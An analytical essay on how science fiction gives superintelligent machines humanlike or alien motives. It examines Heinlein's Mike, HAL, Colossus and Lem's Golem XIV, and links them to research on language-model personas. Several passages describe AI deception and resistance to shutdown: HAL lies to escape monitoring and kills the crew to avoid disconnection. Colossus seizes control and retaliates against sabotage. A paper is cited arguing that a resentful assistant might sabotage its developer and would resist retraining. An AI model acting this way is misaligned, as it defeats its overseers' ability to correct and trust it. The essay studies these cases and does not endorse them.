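# Humanlike Motives and Alien Cognition in Fiction about Superhuman AI

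## What makes a fictional superintelligence humanlike or alien?

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some science fiction writers give it human feelings, such as loneliness, hatred of its makers, or a desire to rule. Others, notably the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem and the Canadian novelist Peter Watts, try to depict minds that do not work like ours.

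Mike, the computer in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), is lonely and wants company. He runs the telephones, air, water and sewage of a lunar colony, and he plays jokes, such as issuing a janitor a pay cheque that is too large by ten million billion dollars. Mannie, the repairman who narrates the book, goes to find out why. Mannie is the only human who chats with Mike, while everyone else on the Moon only types programs into him. When Mannie offers to find Mike somebody else to talk to, Mike answers that he "would enjoy talking to a not-stupid."

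In Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, the fictional scientist who introduces the lectures of Golem XIV, a military supercomputer, warns that practically all human motives are alien to it, that it has no personality of its own, and that it lacks the brain structures behind human emotion. Golem can adopt any personality it likes, but it has no lasting self that could miss other people.

Lem's depiction looks like the more careful guide to what a real AI would want, because it assumes less. But real AI systems now learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the results as "shockingly human-like". So Mike may be more realistic than he seems, though that depends a good deal on which of his traits one means.

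### Four features that come apart

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, sorted 115 science fiction examples into people, machines, helpers and infrastructure, and placed them on two axes, intelligence and humanity. A single humanity axis can separate a robot butler from a spaceship's life support, but it is too coarse for examining what an AI wants, because a writer can make the same machine humanlike in one respect and alien in another. The respects that matter most here are its goals, how it thinks, whether it is conscious, and how it talks.

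A goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour reliably works towards, whether or not the system feels any desire. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes goals as internal states that keep steering a system to particular ends even when something disturbs or redirects it. A chess computer can have a goal in this sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity, use the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that Deep Blue behaved as though it wanted to win but had no passion for chess. A humanlike motive is a goal or drive of a kind humans have because of their biology and social life, such as loneliness, revenge or ambition.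 An alien goal, such as turning the whole world into paperclips, can be very easy to understand even though no human has it.

Alien cognition is thinking that reaches its results by processes, concepts or drives that humans do not share. Its results can still seem misleadingly human. In 1996 an early version of Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against Kasparov, who called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". As Yudkowsky and Soares explain, the machine had found the move by searching through vast numbers of positions, with only a crude measure of how good each one was. Heinlein gives a comic example. Mike tells Mannie a childish riddle (why is a laser beam like a goldfish? because neither one can whistle), then explains that he made it up by analysing all 3,207 riddles in his memory and using the result for "random synthesis", a method no child would use.

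Writers and readers tend to assume that consciousness, meaning subjective experience, arrives with intelligence. The two usually occur together in humans, but *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a body of research that separates consciousness from intelligence, language, attention, introspection and the sense of self. The same paper discusses a finding that the more knowledge chatbots displayed, the less conscious people took them to be. One explanation it offers is that very high or alien intelligence makes a system seem less human. If so, people's impressions of consciousness depend partly on familiarity, which is a poor guide to whether a system has experiences. Lem made a similar separation while writing Golem's lecture. In *Lem at Amazon*, he recalls concluding that a brain can exist without a personality, and that simulating one fixed character would constrain Golem's mind.

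The last feature, manner of speaking, is probably the worst evidence about the others, but it is also the evidence readers get most of. A novelist has to write the machine's lines in a human language, and some novelists draw attention to the mismatch between the speech and the mind behind it. Mike says "please", though nobody taught him to, and Mannie doubts that he means it any more than people do. Golem imitates emotions because humans then understand its sentences more accurately. In Watts's *Blindsight* (2006), an alien structure called Rorschach swears at a human crew and threatens them in fluent English, but the crew's linguists judge that it does not understand the language. The AI that runs the crew's ship speaks through a vampire officer because humans dislike taking orders from machines.

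The table below classifies five well-known cases. AM, from Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", is a war computer that wipes out nearly all of humanity and keeps five survivors alive to torture them. HAL 9000 is the ship's computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Rorschach, from Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*, is an alien artefact. Nobody in the novel establishes that it is an AI, but it is included because its speech is so humanlike and its mind so alien.

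| | Goals | Way of thinking | Consciousness | Manner of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike | Humanlike: company, amusement | Mixed: childlike curiosity, machine methods and speed | Yes, as far as Mannie is concerned | Humanlike |
| AM | Humanlike: revenge | Godlike in power, otherwise barely described | Yes | Humanlike, full of hatred |
| HAL 9000 | Mixed: the mission, its own survival | Close to a very capable human's | Left open in the film | Humanlike, calm and polite |
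| Golem XIV | Alien, except for curiosity | Alien | Left open; no emotional life | Humanlike when it chooses |
| Rorschach | Alien and obscure | Alien | None, in the crew's view | Humanlike, down to the swearing |

The last column hardly varies, while the first ranges from revenge to something the characters cannot work out. These five would form a single group if sorted by how they sound, but at least three if sorted by their goals. Some of the entries are debatable, especially HAL's, but changing a few of them would not make the two columns correspond.

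### Anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism

Anthropomorphism is assuming without further argument that a non-human mind works or feels as a human does. Mechanomorphism is assuming, also without further argument, that an AI must be cold, rigid or blind because it is a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate each with a story about how AI might turn on us.

Yudkowsky and Soares's example of anthropomorphism is a story in which people work future AIs hard without pay, and the AIs take offence and avenge themselves on humanity. Nothing in the story explains why a highly intelligent machine would contain whatever produces vengefulness or a sense of fairness in human brains. Their mechanomorphic example is an AI that blindly carries on with its task until the work destroys humanity, never realising that anybody would have minded. This treats a superintelligence as a mindless machine. A system good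 enough at predicting the world to be that dangerous would know what its operators had meant, and the worry is that it would not care. The film *The Matrix* makes both errors. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, its machines are cold and logical inside because machines are cold and hard outside, and they therefore feel disgust at messy human emotions, although disgust is itself such an emotion.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI is likely to destroy humanity, so in the first two examples they are, to their credit, rejecting arguments for their own conclusion. This makes clear that the mistake they have in mind is a missing step in the argument. "The AI will want revenge" is not a fallacy if somebody gives a reason why this AI, with this history, would come to want revenge.

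A fictional machine does not become a well-imagined alien just because it has no feelings. The emotionless computer that plays only "logical" chess is as much a stock figure as the lonely one, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that both come from imagining a human mind with some parts removed. Kasparov thought of machines this way in 1989, when he told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him because a machine would always remain a machine. He expected it to play badly because it would lack intuition. Deep Blue more or less did lack intuition, but it beat him by other means.

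### How developers make a language model

Whether anyone can supply the missing step for a real AI depends on how developers build it. Most people now use "AI" to mean large language models, which developers build in two stages.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text, including books, news articles, computer code and arguments on web forums. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, it must have learned something about how multiplication works, and to continue a story, it has to keep track of what the characters want. Marks and colleagues gave a Claude model that had only been pre-trained the opening of a story in which Linda hopes her ex-colleague David will recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the same job, is torn between friendship and ambition, and finally writes her a lukewarm reference. Because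 the training text includes ambitious people, a model needs a working model of ambition to predict that text well. A character that a language model can simulate in this way is called a persona.

In post-training, developers train the model further to act as an assistant or agent. They have it reply to users in conversations and adjust it to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The persona selection model, the hypothesis that gives Marks and colleagues' paper its title, is that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many personas the model learned in pre-training. On this view, the language model is something like an author, and the assistant that users talk to is something like its character.

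Marks and colleagues then arrive at nearly the same scenario that Yudkowsky and Soares use as their example of bad reasoning, an unpaid AI taking revenge, but they give an argument for it. If the assistant persona has many human traits and also believes that humans have forced it to do menial work without its consent, the model may simulate it as resentful, because that is how a humanlike character in such a position would plausibly feel. A resentful assistant might then sabotage its developer. The argument may be wrong. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains, and whether there might be some other source of agency behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange ends that nobody asked for. This is now a disagreement about what training does, and evidence can bear on it. Nobody has to settle whether the assistant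 feels resentment, because resentment that exists only as a pattern in the model's behaviour would be enough for the sabotage.

### Three tests: origin, prediction and transfer

All this suggests some questions to ask about a story. They are about whether a reader can use the depiction to think about goals, which is separate from how good the story is. Mike, for example, is a wonderful character whatever the answers are.

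The test of origin is whether the author explains where the goal came from. Heinlein explains how Mike becomes conscious, but not why he then wants company. The colony's managers keep adding hardware to Mike until he has about one and a half times as many artificial neurons as a human brain has real ones, and then he wakes up. Mannie remarks that Mike has no instincts, no inborn traits and no human rearing, which if anything makes his wish for company harder to explain. The reader has to assume that anything awake and alone must be lonely, which is anthropomorphism by the definition above.

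Mike does much better on prediction, meaning whether a reader could derive the machine's next act from its goal and situation. Mannie does this in the first chapter. He reasons that a curious machine with a crude sense of humour and control of the colony's life support will play more jokes, and that the next one might be leaving the oxygen out of the air. As a sensible precaution, he offers to review Mike's jokes in advance. Marks and colleagues reason about a real system in the same way when they predict that, because Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, it would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them.

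A depiction of a superintelligence should still pass if a reader can't foresee every move, as long as the goal rules some outcomes in and others out. Kasparov did not foresee Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice, and anyone who could always predict its next move could have played as well as it did. But an onlooker could predict that its moves would tend towards winning. If a goal rules nothing out, the reader learns only that the machine is mysterious. Lem comes close to this when his fictional scientist concedes that Golem is unpredictable and that its hosts no longer know how it chooses which guests may speak.

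The last test is transfer: does the origin in the story resemble the way people make real AI systems? A story can do well on the other two and fail this one. An author might work out with great care how a computer bred by natural selection came to fear death, and every act might follow from that fear, and it would still say little about a system that got its goals some other way. (An exception is any goal that nearly every mind would have reason to adopt, whatever its origin. Instrumental convergence is the claim that survival and resources are goals of this sort.)

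Mike's awakening is a poor guide to how real AI might come to have humanlike motives. Developers do build ever larger models, but the persona selection model gives no reason to expect loneliness from size alone. It explains such traits by the text a model learned from and the training that followed. Heinlein briefly mentions something closer to the real process. Mike reads endlessly, first on microfilm and then, once he has a scanner for paper, every book on the Moon. A mind that formed itself on human books might well pick up loneliness from them, as the Claude model picked up David's ambition. In that opening chapter, at least, Heinlein never connects Mike's reading with his wish for company.

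## Why do stories give superintelligences loneliness, hatred and ambition?

Writers give machines human wants mostly because human readers have to care what happens next. This explains why Mike is lonely, but it isn't evidence about whether a real machine would be. Many writers also give a cause for what the machine wants, and some of these causes are much better than others.

### Motives that arrive with consciousness

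Mike's loneliness drives the plot of *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*. Mannie and two friends, a political agitator called Wyoh and an elderly professor, want to free the Moon from the Lunar Authority, which owns Mike. When they ask Mike for the odds, he says nothing for thirteen and a half minutes, then apologises because they have only one chance in seven. The humans are gamblers, so they are delighted. Mike can't see why, and points out that the odds are "against us". Wyoh notices that he has included himself. Mannie has just told the professor that Mike takes no interest in politics, and nothing suggests he was wrong. Mike sides with the revolutionaries because he wants friends.

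Before he meets Mike, the professor asks why a machine that is disloyal to its owners would be loyal to the conspirators. Mannie can only say he has a feeling it would, because he treats Mike well and Mike treats him well in return. That is weak assurance for people staking their lives on it. Social animals tend to return kindness, but Heinlein gives no reason why a computer would. A little later, Mannie makes a more promising remark: "Mike isn't human. But all he knows he got from humans." He says this to defend Mike's judgement and doesn't apply it to Mike's loneliness, which it would explain just as well.

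The book never settles what made Mike a person, and this matters again at the end. After a bombing raid on the computer complex, Mike still answers typed questions but never talks to anyone again. Mannie wonders whether the damage left him with too few connections for self-awareness, but engineers repaired him long ago. He also wonders whether Mike is too frightened to speak, but Mike was never afraid of anything. The ending is moving, and it fits the rest of the book, since characters who don't know what made Mike a person can't work out why he stopped being one.

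AM, the war computer in Ellison's story, wants people to suffer. According to LitCharts' study guide, *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, the story opens in the prisoners' 109th year inside the machine. Four of them are looking up at the hanging corpse of the fifth, Gorrister, when Gorrister himself walks in. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* quotes AM's best-known speech, in which it boasts of its 387.44 million miles of printed circuits. AM tells the prisoners that engraving the word "hate" on every tiny stretch of those circuits would not express a billionth of what it feels.

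Ellison's narrator, Ted, explains that people gave AM a mind by accident and then left it trapped, able to think but unable to go anywhere or do anything with its thoughts. Its cruelty is revenge for that. Confinement would be enough to make a human prisoner want revenge, but it isn't clear why it would bother a war computer. Ted says that machines have always loathed the soft creatures who build them, which assumes the hatred it is meant to explain. Scientific American notes that many neuroscientists think consciousness may not require biological tissue. If they are right, a machine like AM might have experiences, but that wouldn't explain why it hates people.

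AM does well on prediction. Although its tortures are inventive, a reader can predict that it will keep its victims alive and stop them from escaping into death. When the prisoners kill one another out of mercy and only Ted is left, AM turns him into a soft, mouthless thing that cannot harm itself. But these predictions are easy once a reader accepts that AM hates its prisoners. AM does badly on transfer. A reader who took it as a model would expect any powerful captive machine to resent its captors, but would need a further argument to justify that expectation, such as the one Marks and colleagues make about resentful personas.

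Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, finds that films from *2001* to *The Matrix* share a pattern in which a machine becomes conscious, rebels against its creators and goes beyond its programming. For Mike and AM, becoming conscious takes the place of an explanation of their motives. HAL fits the pattern poorly, although Goode includes him.

### Colossus, HAL and the trouble with orders

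In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), Charles Forbin builds a computer to control America's nuclear weapons and prevent war. According to the science fiction website Worlds Without End, he designs it not to understand emotion so that it will decide faster and more logically. Then the Soviet Union announces a similar machine, Guardian, and Colossus asks to communicate with it. Hachette, the novel's publisher, emphasizes this request in its description of the book because Colossus should not be able to ask for anything. The two machines join forces and use their missiles to take over the world.

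Colossus's seeming ambition doesn't require a love of power. The magazine Strange Horizons, discussing the 1970 film of the book, explains that humans are the great source of war, so a machine that must guarantee peace must control humans. By the same reasoning, Colossus will not tolerate sabotage, because a disabled Colossus prevents no wars, and it will probably punish saboteurs severely enough to deter others. In the novel, according to the Wikipedia article *Colossus (novel)*, it discovers that someone has tampered with a warhead at an American silo and responds by detonating the warhead and firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles.

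This is the kind of ambition that instrumental convergence describes, where power is a means to some other end. Jones also avoids the mechanomorphic mistake of a machine that never realises people would object to what it does. Colossus knows that they object, and assures Forbin that in time they will respect and even love it. Forbin answers "Never!", and Jones ends the book with "Never?" Colossus's goal does not obviously explain why it should care about love, unless people who love it are easier to keep at peace.

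Colossus applies only moderately well to real AI. Any sufficiently capable system with the goal of peace, and no other goals to restrain it, would also seek control. But Jones's machine has exactly the goal its designers specified, and developers of language models do not write a single goal into a system and switch it on.

In Stanley Kubrick's film of *2001*, HAL reports a fault in a working antenna unit. When he learns that the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole plan to disconnect him, he kills Poole and the three hibernating crew members. Kubrick leaves viewers to work out why. Goode describes HAL as a supercilious but benign assistant who becomes a "murderous psychopath", which is a fair account of how it feels to watch. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote his novel alongside the film, had a more interesting explanation that begins with two instructions HAL was given.

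In Clarke's version, HAL's makers designed him to process information accurately, without distorting or concealing it. Mission planners then told him the real purpose of the voyage, which was to investigate signs of alien intelligence, and ordered him to hide it from Bowman and Poole. The two men relied on HAL for everything, so he could not escape the conflict, and he began to make mistakes. In the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, reconstructs what came next. HAL reported the antenna fault in order to break contact with Earth, where people were checking his performance. The report was a lie, so it made the conflict worse and led the astronauts to distrust him. HAL had never slept, so he took disconnection to be death. He also had orders to carry on the mission alone in an emergency. Killing the crew would protect him, leave nobody to deceive and allow the mission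 to continue.

HAL therefore does much better than AM on the test of origin. Ellison has to suppose that machines hate people, whereas Clarke has to suppose only that officials gave a capable machine two orders it could not obey together, and that it looked for a way out. Osawa and colleagues similarly place HAL in a group of fictional AIs, some of which run out of control because of dilemmas in human orders. Clarke does draw on human psychology when he compares HAL to a neurotic and has Chandra diagnose something like psychosis. But HAL's killings still make sense without the psychiatric language, while AM's hatred does not.

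If the duty to deceive caused the trouble, HAL should become reliable once nobody requires him to lie, and in the later story he does. In Peter Hyams's 1984 film of *2010*, the crew of a second ship need HAL to fire his own ship's engines so that they can get clear of Jupiter in time. Chandra finally tells him that his ship will not survive, and HAL thanks him for the truth and does as they ask.

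HAL's conflict between secrecy and honesty is an ordinary one for real AI systems. A company that builds a product on a language model may give it confidential instructions, while the model's developer has trained it to be honest with users. Most such conflicts are harmless, and HAL is not evidence that they tend to end in murder. But a reader who remembers HAL will ask what a system's instructions were, and who gave them, before deciding that it is malevolent.

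### Samantha outgrows her job

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Samantha is an operating system with a warm voice and no body. She organises the email of a lonely man called Theodore, and the two fall in love. For a while she wants what a person in her position might want, including a body, and worries about whether her feelings are real. Later she talks to thousands of other people while talking to Theodore, and admits to being in love with 641 of them. Finally she and the other operating systems leave for somewhere humans cannot follow. Goode explains that she has grown, and that her curiosity and appetite for existence have become too large for one man's company and can only be satisfied by a community of AIs.

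Jonze explains Samantha's origin in only a couple of lines, though that is more than Mike gets. She tells Theodore that she draws on the personalities of the many programmers who wrote her, and that she grows through her own experiences. The programmers' personalities would account for her humanlike wants, and her growth would account for her leaving those wants behind. Her makers also have an obvious commercial reason to want a product that customers grow attached to. A mind assembled from human personalities is at least loosely similar to one trained on human writing, so the film also does fairly well on transfer.

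Prediction is harder. Once Samantha starts to outpace Theodore, a viewer can guess that she will want more than he can offer, but not what that will be. A mind with a growing appetite for experience might have wanted more computers to run on, including the ones people were using. Jonze's operating systems apparently need nothing that humans have, so the film can end sadly rather than violently. Lem's Golem also leaves humans behind, though it has no romance with any of them.

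### Drama for a human audience

*Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021) explains these characters by the needs of the story rather than by how machines work. Science fiction tells human dramas to human audiences, so writers create the kind of AI each drama needs, such as a machine that can love for a romance or one that wants to rule for a story about tyranny. Hermann finds two basic storylines in popular film, in which an embodied AI tries to be more human or a computer system yearns to dominate humanity. Both require capabilities far beyond the real technology, which writers supply because the plot needs them.

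On this view, the machines often stand for human concerns. Colossus represents dictatorship and the helplessness of individuals under it. *Her* is partly about gender, since companies give their digital assistants female voices to suit the expectations of developers and users. Hermann also cites a reading of HAL as a metaphor for organisations that cannot admit their flaws and blame human error instead. This reading fits Clarke's explanation, in which an organisation did cause the disaster.

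If Hermann is right about drama, as she surely is for the most part, the number of lonely or power-hungry machines in fiction is not evidence that real machines would be like them, because writers would have invented them anyway. It is also not evidence against humanlike motives, since an engineer could end up with a humanlike machine for reasons unrelated to drama.

Hermann also claims, more strongly, that machines do not have intentions and that stories about wilful AI distract people from what governments and companies do with the technology, such as surveillance and discrimination. The worry about distraction is reasonable, but the claim about intentions rests on the AI of the time. One of her examples is AlphaGo, which only played Go. The claim is much harder to defend for systems that pursue a task for hours and work around obstacles, at least if having an intention only requires having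 a goal in the thin sense that Deep Blue had one.

Hermann picked her main films partly because they were international hits, so they aren't evidence of how common such machines are. Osawa and colleagues come closest to a count. Experts from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan helped them gather 115 examples dating from 1912 to 2019. Of the 115, 93 came from novels, and 55 came from Japan and 52 from the United States. Two experts rated each AI from 0 to 1 on traits including consciousness and friendliness to humans, and the four groups are based on those ratings.

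| Group | Example | Number | Average consciousness | Average friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Astro Boy | 46 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Helpers | HAL 9000 | 26 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure | Skynet in *The Terminator* | 25 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Machines | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 18 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

Writers evidently give AIs consciousness freely, since 97 of the 115 AIs belong to groups that average above 0.8 for it. They give AIs hatred less often than the famous cases suggest. The most humanlike group is also the friendliest, and its most common job is housework. Even the infrastructure group has a high average for friendliness, although it includes Skynet, a military system that tries to exterminate humanity.

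Osawa and colleagues did not code motives, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the AIs are lonely, vengeful or ambitious. The experts also chose AIs for variety and influence, and kept the original where several were alike, so stock characters are probably more common in the genre than in the collection. Every infrastructure AI in the collection dates from 1970 or later, although Mike and Colossus, both from 1966, seem to fit the description.

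### When the makers want a humanlike mind

The best defence of giving fictional AIs humanlike motives is that somebody might build such motives in deliberately. Hermann remarks that machines are not naturally humanlike, and that developers decide to make them so for economic or other purposes. One of her examples is Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* (2001), in which David, a robot boy, is a new model designed to need love once someone has "imprinted" him. His human family abandons him, and he spends the rest of the film trying to win back his mother. His need for love is at least as human as AM's hatred, but viewers know that his makers gave it to him.

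Iain M. Banks extends the idea to superintelligence. His Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), portray a rich interstellar society in which AIs called Minds run the starships and vast artificial habitats. The Minds have no practical need of the humans aboard but look after them anyway. They also joke, gossip, quarrel and give their ships names such as *Of Course I Still Love You*. In his essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994), Banks explains that the Culture designs its AIs to want to live, to want experience and understanding, and to find their existence rewarding.

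In *Look to Windward* (2000), Banks briefly describes what happens when designers leave these motives out. A civilisation can build a "perfect" AI, one with none of its makers' cultural character, but such an AI always Sublimes at once, meaning that it leaves the material universe for another kind of existence. This is rather puzzling, because a mind with no leanings would have no more reason to leave than to stay. Banks presents the departures as something civilisations have observed and doesn't explain them. The sounder idea behind them is that an AI's interest in people must have a source, so makers who want that interest need to provide one.

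Iain M. Banks's *Look to Windward* shows how much a writer gains by explaining why a machine has a humanlike emotion. The Mind that runs the habitat of Masaq' was a warship eight centuries earlier, and it still grieves over the people it killed and the twin it lost. In the end it chooses to die. A reader can derive this grief from the Mind's design and history, because the Culture made it to care about people and it then had to kill some of them. Without such an explanation, grief in a computer would normally look like plain anthropomorphism.

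Readers also know a good deal about how grief and loneliness work, so they will notice if a character's behaviour doesn't fit these motives. Few could tell whether Golem was acting out of character. Because loneliness is so familiar, readers may fail to notice that Heinlein never explains why Mike is lonely. Even so, a motive they understand, with a cause they can inspect, gives them more to reason with than one that is merely strange.

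Banks's fiction is least helpful on transfer, because the designers of his Minds are themselves Minds with thousands of years of practice. They can generally give a new Mind roughly the character they intend, and it generally keeps that character, although a few turn out eccentric.

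## What does Lem's Golem XIV want?

Banks's Minds mostly turn out as their designers intended, but Golem XIV doesn't. The American government pays for a supreme military planner, but the machine would rather work out why anything exists. Lem explains very carefully why such a mind would lack human feelings, but he is less careful in explaining why it would want anything else, and its motives are surprisingly familiar.

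Lem wrote *Golem XIV* in two stages. The opening documents and the first lecture came out in Polish in 1973, in a collection of introductions to nonexistent books. According to *Lecture XLIII*, on the bibliographical website Telltale Books, the second lecture followed in August 1981, when *Golem XIV* appeared as a separate book. The whole work was published in English in 1985, in Marc Heine's translation of the collection, *Imaginary Magnitude*.

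Lem's *Golem XIV* is a mock scholarly edition. An invented title page in a 2019 Polish edition gives the publisher as Indiana University Press and the year as 2047. Irving Creve, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contributes an admiring foreword. A second, hostile introduction, by someone who helped create Golem, warns readers that they are hearing the voice of the Pentagon. These are followed by instructions for first-time visitors, two lectures by Golem, and an afterword that Creve's colleague Richard Popp wrote after Creve's death. Lem never narrates from inside Golem's mind, so readers have to compare what an admirer, a critic and Golem say, and all three have reasons to slant their accounts.

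### The machines that gave up on war

In Creve's history, Golem XII serves as chief of the general staff during a crisis over Patagonia in 2023. It measures a general's IQ and refuses to work with him, then insults three members of a Senate commission, and the authorities dismantle it. Golem XIII has a "schizophrenic defect" and never leaves the factory. Golem XIV takes nearly two years to set up. It then tells a meeting of experts that it has no interest in the Pentagon's military doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it doesn't change its mind when threatened with dismantling.

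The Pentagon's last hope is a machine of a completely new design called Honest Annie, with "Annie" short for "annihilator". She receives nine months of factual and ethical education, then stops answering anybody. Investigators also find an army computer, Supermaster, which tells a congressional committee that geopolitics is nothing compared with ontology, the study of what exists. A general tries to assault Supermaster. According to Creve, the United States has spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers"; "luminal" is Lem's word for machines that think with light.

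The Pentagon eventually puts Golem and Annie on permanent loan to MIT. Golem lectures there for six years and then suddenly departs. Annie stopped talking to humans long before, and in its last lecture Golem says it suspects she is preparing to travel further.

Lem's joke depends on a large assumption, that intelligence itself pushes a mind towards ultimate questions. Several machines, from more than one manufacturer, all lose interest in war, and those that go on talking prefer philosophy. An expert witness tells the court that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave. Even if that is right, a mind could refuse to be a slave and still like planning wars. The witness doesn't explain why intelligence would lead to philosophy. Golem comes closer to providing a mechanism in its second lecture.

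### Why Golem calls itself Nobody

In Lecture XLIII, "About Itself", Golem addresses a party of European philosophers who want to know why it says "I" when it claims to be nobody. Its short answer is that it is more like water, which can fill any channel, than like a particular body of water such as the Amazon or the Baltic. It says "I" only because human languages require a pronoun.

Golem's lack of love is what pains its admirers most. Golem quotes St Paul's remark that a person without love is nothing, agrees that it has none, and adds that it doesn't want any. Golem explains that early organisms, like amoebas, could not diagnose what was happening inside them. Evolution therefore developed a system of pleasure and pain that gets organisms to eat, drink and mate without needing to know what these acts are for. In its account, love and generosity belong to the same system, and extend an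 organism's selfishness to creatures that resemble it. Golem can inspect itself directly and says that nothing in it is hidden, so it has no use for a system designed for organisms that lack this ability.

This explanation works well for hunger, since a machine that can read its own power supply has no need to feel hungry. It works less well for love, because knowing what a feeling is for doesn't make the feeling go away. Someone who knows that a taste for sugar helped their ancestors through lean times still wants cake. Golem says it has no love because of what it knows, but the better explanation is Creve's, that nobody built the emotional parts of a human brain into Golem.

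Golem next argues that in animals, individual character and the instinct for self-preservation evolved before intelligence, which was a later aid in a struggle already under way. If intelligence first developed to serve the self, Golem reasons, it can also exist without serving it. Humans failed to see this because the only intelligence they had ever met was in brains that had bodies to look after. When they began to build thinking machines, they assumed that they would have to reproduce a human brain and consciousness, which Golem compares to thinking that electricity requires storm clouds.

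Golem therefore thinks that a mind may be "uninhabited", meaning that there can be thinking of the highest order with no one in particular doing it. Golem's own choices seem to contradict this. It sometimes changes the subject of a session, and it lets some guests attend only if they keep silent. Golem replies that a choice can come from calculation as well as from a personality. Its example of partiality without a person is evolution, which isn't anybody but has ruthlessly one-sided effects. If there can be cruelty with nobody behind it, there can also be "good will behind which stands no one".

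The conclusion that a mind can lack a self and still have goals is sound, but evolution is a slightly awkward example, since Golem has already said in its first lecture that evolution planned nothing and desired nothing. Deep Blue would have been a better example because it did choose its moves.

Golem also claims that "the more Intelligence in a mind, the less person in it," and that it would have to degrade itself to become a person. It asks the philosophers to think of somebody so absorbed in a problem that everything personal disappears from their thoughts, and then to imagine a far more intense form of that state. On this view, a strong, fixed personality is a collection of defects, because it ties a mind to a narrow range of issues that use up much of its strength.

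The claim that intelligence and personality compete is much harder to believe. A single mind with intelligence but no personality would prove that the two can be separated, but to show that they compete, Golem needs a reason that applies to minds in general. The example of the absorbed thinker doesn't provide one. She gets up from her desk with the same temper and ambitions as before, and her character may also be why she chose the problem.

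Acting like a person also seems to take little of Golem's capacity. The instructions for visitors explain that Golem usually devotes between a tenth and a hundredth of itself to a session, and that it has ninety outlets through which it can do other work at the same time. Golem could fairly object that being a character demands more than playing one, because a fixed character determines what the whole mind cares about. But Golem appears to have a fixed interest of its own, and has spent six years at MIT pursuing it.

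### What is left when the feelings are gone

Golem's human colleagues disagree about whether it is interested in people. Popp thinks it isn't, because it knows it can learn nothing essential from them. Creve thinks it is very interested in humans as a species, and that it has no interest in literature because it cares more about what humans have in common than about how they differ. Golem once said that the whole of Dostoevsky could be reduced to two rings in an algebra of conflict. New visitors read in their instructions that Golem has no wish to humiliate them, and that its behaviour makes most sense if they assume it cares about truth.

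Creve also says that Golem shares only one trait with humans, an intense and purely intellectual curiosity that nothing can restrain. He admits that this gives him little. He is grateful to Golem and attached to it, but he has noticed that it tries to ignore signs of affection, as though it didn't know what to do with them.

Near the end of the lecture, Golem explains what it wants. It says it has no tasks it cannot drop, no heritage to protect, and no feelings or bodily pleasures, so it can only be "a philosopher on the attack." Since it exists, it wants to know what existence is, where it came from and where it leads.

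Golem removes the other motives one by one and treats curiosity as what is left, but the argument doesn't show that any motive must remain. A mind with no duties, feelings or pleasures might do nothing. Banks has the same problem with his "perfect" AIs, which have no leanings and yet always choose to leave the universe.

Lem doesn't explain where Golem's curiosity comes from, though he could have used an idea from the same lecture. Golem says that human beings come to pursue the body's rewards for their own sake, though these began as a means to survival. Something similar might have happened to a military computer, which has to be good at finding things out in order to plan wars it can win. If the habit of inquiry outlasted the interest in winning, the result would be a machine much like Golem. But Golem never says this about itself.

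Golem gets a mixed result on the test of origin. Lem gives good reasons why it isn't lonely or vengeful, while Heinlein and Ellison never explain why their machines are. But Lem gives a much weaker reason for the motive that drives the story.

That motive isn't very alien, either. Golem tells the philosophers that it resembles them almost perfectly in one respect, a hunger for infinity. It wants what a metaphysician wants, and it is strange mostly because Lem has taken away the metaphysician's career, family and fear of death.

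### The ladder

Golem's curiosity has practical consequences. Golem believes that intelligence cannot grow smoothly. A growing mind keeps running into barriers, which Golem calls zones of silence, where its old way of working fails before a new one has taken over. The natural evolution of the human brain stopped at the first of these. A mind that enters a zone cannot know beforehand whether it will get through or be trapped, because only minds that have already got through can have the theory needed to predict this.

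To pass the first barrier, Golem divided itself into a part to be rebuilt and a part to do the rebuilding. It also prepared an emergency routine to revive it if the attempt failed. It now thinks the routine couldn't have worked and that it was lucky. Golem XIII went in at a different place and got higher, but became stuck there, and its builders took this for schizophrenia.

Honest Annie has passed one more barrier than Golem. She releases nuclear energy by thinking in the right way, so she runs without the electricity supply, which has puzzled MIT's experts for some time. Golem could follow her, but it is waiting because there are several routes, and taking one would mean giving up the rest.

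Minds higher up the ladder would need a great deal of room. One in the twelfth zone would need an ocean for cooling, and one in the eighteenth would turn the continents to lava, so it would have to leave the Earth. Golem imagines such a mind forming a ring around the Sun, later becoming something like a small star, and finally hovering at the edge of a black hole, perhaps to find a way out of the universe. Golem suggests that minds doing this cause some of the violent events astronomers observe, which would explain why no one is sending humanity messages.

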